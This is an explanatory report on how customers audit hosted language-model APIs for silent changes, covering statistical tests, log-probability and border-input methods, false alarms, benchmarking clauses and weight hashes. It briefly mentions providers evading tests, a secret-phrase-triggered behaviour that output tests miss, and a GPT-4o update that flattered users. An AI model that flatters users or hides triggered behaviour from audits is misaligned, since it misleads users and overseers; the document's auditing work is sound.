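The customer has to compare distributions, meaning how often each possible answer occurs, because models usually choose words partly at random. Comparing two answers word for word doesn't work even with the randomness switched off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched it off for two open models and 100 prompts, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies.

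### A test with 20 answers

Suppose the firm that makes software for clinics asks its model to name a colour, ten times in March and ten times in September. The model answers "blue" nine times in March and once in September. A two-sample test shows whether this could easily be chance:

1. The firm starts from the null hypothesis, which is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution.
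2. It sets a threshold in advance. Here it will raise an alarm if the null hypothesis would produce such a large difference less than 1% of the time.
3. It calculates a statistic, a single number that measures the difference. The share of "blue" answers fell from 0.9 to 0.1, so the statistic is 0.8.
4. It pools the 20 answers and considers every way of dividing them into two groups of ten. There are 184,756 ways, and under the null hypothesis the real division is no more likely than any other.
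5. It counts the divisions with a difference of at least 0.8. There are 202, so the probability, called the p-value, is 202/184,756, or about 0.1%. This is below the threshold, and the firm raises an alarm.

If the model had answered "blue" eight times in March and twice in September, the p-value would have been 2.3%, too high to raise an alarm. A larger sample can detect smaller differences. Hundreds of answers can be divided in too many ways to count, so software tries a random selection.

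### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changing answers, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these versions as separate snapshots, and the study didn't look for a hidden update. In the study's first version, the March version of GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

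The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that every number in this test was prime. It reported that, when given 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version almost none. The answers had changed drastically, but neither version could really recognise primes.

Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with the essay's result because they picked the non-primes at random, so about half were even and easy to rule out, whereas the essay left out numbers with small factors. A two-sample test would have detected a change with either set of numbers, but it couldn't have shown whether GPT-4 had become worse.

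An overall score can also hide changes. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. To see how much answers varied by chance, Chen and colleagues ran some tests twice on the same version. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% when they repeated the survey on one version.

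The survey had 1,506 questions, which is a lot for a daily check. A later project that ran standard tests on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a cheaper test that compares longer texts and doesn't need to know which answers are correct. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. "The cat sat" and "the dog sat", for example, match at two positions out of three. The statistic is:

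average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero.

In the main experiment, models continued 25 short extracts from Wikipedia ten times each. With these 250 answers and a 5% threshold, the test detected lower precision or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected further training more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code, so the test prompts don't have to cover the subject of an update.

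Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model hosted by one of nine companies, in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one differed from Meta's weights about as much as a different company's model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

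### Changes that the text barely shows

Cai and colleagues found that text alone often doesn't reveal whether a model is the original or an 8-bit copy. They trained programs to distinguish the two models' answers, and the programs were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Such programs can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. Standard tests were little better at revealing the copy. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits.

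Detection is even harder when a provider mixes answers from the original and altered models. When the 8-bit copy produced only a fifth of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test flagged a change about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an unchanged model. As with other checks, a provider that recognises the test can evade it.

Better prompts make changes of model easier to detect. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model may repeat the same wrong answer every time. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. That is too few comparisons to show that false alarms are rare, since even a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would have a 5% chance of raising none in 16. The test flagged 7 of 28 commercial endpoints, and an audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about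 $0.67.

### Checks cheap enough to run every day

Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the top candidates for the next token. These contain much more information than the token itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token and averages the log probabilities over several requests. In the laboratory, the test could detect a single step of further training. One request an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

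Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is consistent with its promise to keep snapshots fixed but doesn't prove it. Their method can miss small adapters and changes that affect only later parts of an answer, such as its length. It also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned them.

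*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's output text. The researchers look for "border inputs", prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. They set the temperature T, which controls how random the choice of token is, as low as possible. If the model's scores for two tokens differ by d, the higher-scoring token is e<sup>d/T</sup> times as likely as the other.

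Suppose an update moves the scores of two tied tokens apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split changes from 50–50 to about 50.2–49.8, and the customer would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, one token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so the customer almost never sees the less likely one.

A check consists of five such prompts, sent three times each. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model gives the same token for all three sends with probability 1/4, so one prompt isn't enough. It does this on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

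Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They confirmed one using Together AI's changelog, which shows that on January 29 the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. But in a later survey of 131 endpoints, the researchers couldn't find border inputs for about a fifth.

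### False alarms

A test with a 1% threshold raises a false alarm on 1% of the days when nothing has changed. If nothing changes for a year, daily tests will raise about 3.7 false alarms on average (365 × 0.01). The chance of at least one is about 97% (1 − 0.99<sup>365</sup>).

Whether this matters depends on how often models really change. The 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study came from 42.8 years of combined monitoring, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. If every real change causes one alarm, most alarms from a simple daily test are false:

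| Rule for a daily test | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold | 18 | 95% |
| 1% threshold | 3.7 | 81% |
| 0.1% threshold | 0.37 | 30% |
| 1% threshold, confirmed by a second test at 1% | 0.037 | 4% |

Under the last rule, the customer repeats the test with new answers after each alarm and acts only if the second test also fails. An unchanged model would fail both tests about once in 27 years. The rule adds fewer than four tests a year, not counting those that follow real changes.

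The second test also makes it easier to miss a real change. If one test catches 80% of changes, two in a row catch 64%. But a change that lasts is tested again each day, so the probability of catching it within three days is about 95%. A single test with a 0.01% threshold would have the same false-alarm rate but catch only about 29% of changes on any one day, assuming that the statistic follows a normal distribution.

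This calculation assumes that the two tests are independent. If both compare new answers with the same small sample from March, and that sample is unusual, both can fail for the same reason. The customer can avoid this by collecting two samples in March, one for each test.

Large monitoring projects need strict rules for counting a change. The border-input study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, a total of 1,219 checks. A 1% false-alarm rate per check would have produced about 12 false alarms, more than the eight changes the study reported. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the answers were stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. This rule would have excluded the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which was in general use for about three days.

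### How an alarm compares with a changed hash

An output test examines the system that actually answers, so it can expose a provider that reports the March hash while serving another model. It can also detect changes outside the weights:

| Change | Hash of the weight files | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| The provider saves the same weights in another format | Different | No alarm, apart from false ones |
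| The server rounds the weights as it loads them | Same | Sometimes detects it |
| The provider rewrites the system prompt | Same | Often detects it |
| A filter starts blocking medical questions | Same | Detects it if the prompts include such questions |
| The provider trains the model slightly further | Different | The most sensitive tests can detect it |
| Training adds a behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers | Different | Almost certainly misses it |

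An alarm based on outputs alone doesn't show what changed. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model in 78% of trials, but it also flagged the same model with a different reasoning effort in 61%. An alarm is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely after a change of base model as after a change in reasoning effort. The audit flagged small changes in temperature only 8% of the time.

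*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Its test asks a model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. The test takes 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models priced. It was good at detecting substitutions among 16 models, but for some models even a minor change of settings triggered an alarm. An auditor who suspects a substitution can compare the answers with stored samples from likely substitutes. This can identify the best match among them, but only if the model really has changed.

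A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that nothing changed. It may have collected too few answers to detect a small difference, as was often the case between 16-bit and 32-bit weights, or its prompts may not have covered the change. If the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 affected 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic expected, 250 requests drawn at random from that traffic would have had only a 7% chance of including an affected one. Requests to name a colour would have had almost no chance. Two matching hashes rule out any change to the hashed files, however rare its effects. Someone who holds the weights can also use more sensitive output tests. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that checks how the reference model would have ranked each token.

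### Terms of service

Customers may not be allowed to run these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they examined restrict benchmarking. Cohere does so explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI more broadly prohibit using their services to compete with them, which a provider could apply to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. The host Together AI also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", although its public changelog helped confirm one of the changes in the border-input study.

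The broader clauses probably pose a greater risk to rival developers and to researchers who publish comparisons than to a clinic software firm that sends its supplier 15 short prompts a day. But the firm can't be sure, and losing access to the model would stop its product from working.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour that would legally protect testing for governance, auditing and academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The safe harbour would remove an obstacle to testing, but two of these conditions could cause problems. A ban on commercial purposes could exclude the clinic firm, which has one of the best reasons to test. A provider notified beforehand could prepare for the test, so notice should come afterwards.

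Providers can also make testing harder without changing their terms. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token tests there more expensive. OpenAI's own API still allowed them.

### From an alarm to the hash record

An output test is most useful for justifying a request for the hash record and narrowing down when a change occurred. Monthly anchors might show that the weights changed between June 5 and July 5. If the clinic firm's daily test first fails on June 19 and a second test confirms the failure, the firm can ask for the hashes of every component on June 18 and June 19.

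An organization that can see only the model's outputs should save each prompt and answer, along with the time and the model name returned, because it can't recreate the old answers once the provider has replaced the model. It should also ask for the hashes soon, before the provider deletes its records.

The provider's reply determines what the firm does next:

- If the hash of the weights changed, the firm asks for the new version's documentation and repeats its own health tests.
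- If only another component changed, such as the system prompt, the firm asks what is new and tests the features that depend on it.
- If no hash changed, the alarm may be false, the cause may lie outside the manifest, or the record may be wrong. The firm can repeat the test and, if it keeps failing, ask for attestation or for an auditor to recompute some of the saved answers.

The provider may also not explain a suspected change. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details. This is another reason for the clinic firm to put access to the hashes in its contract.
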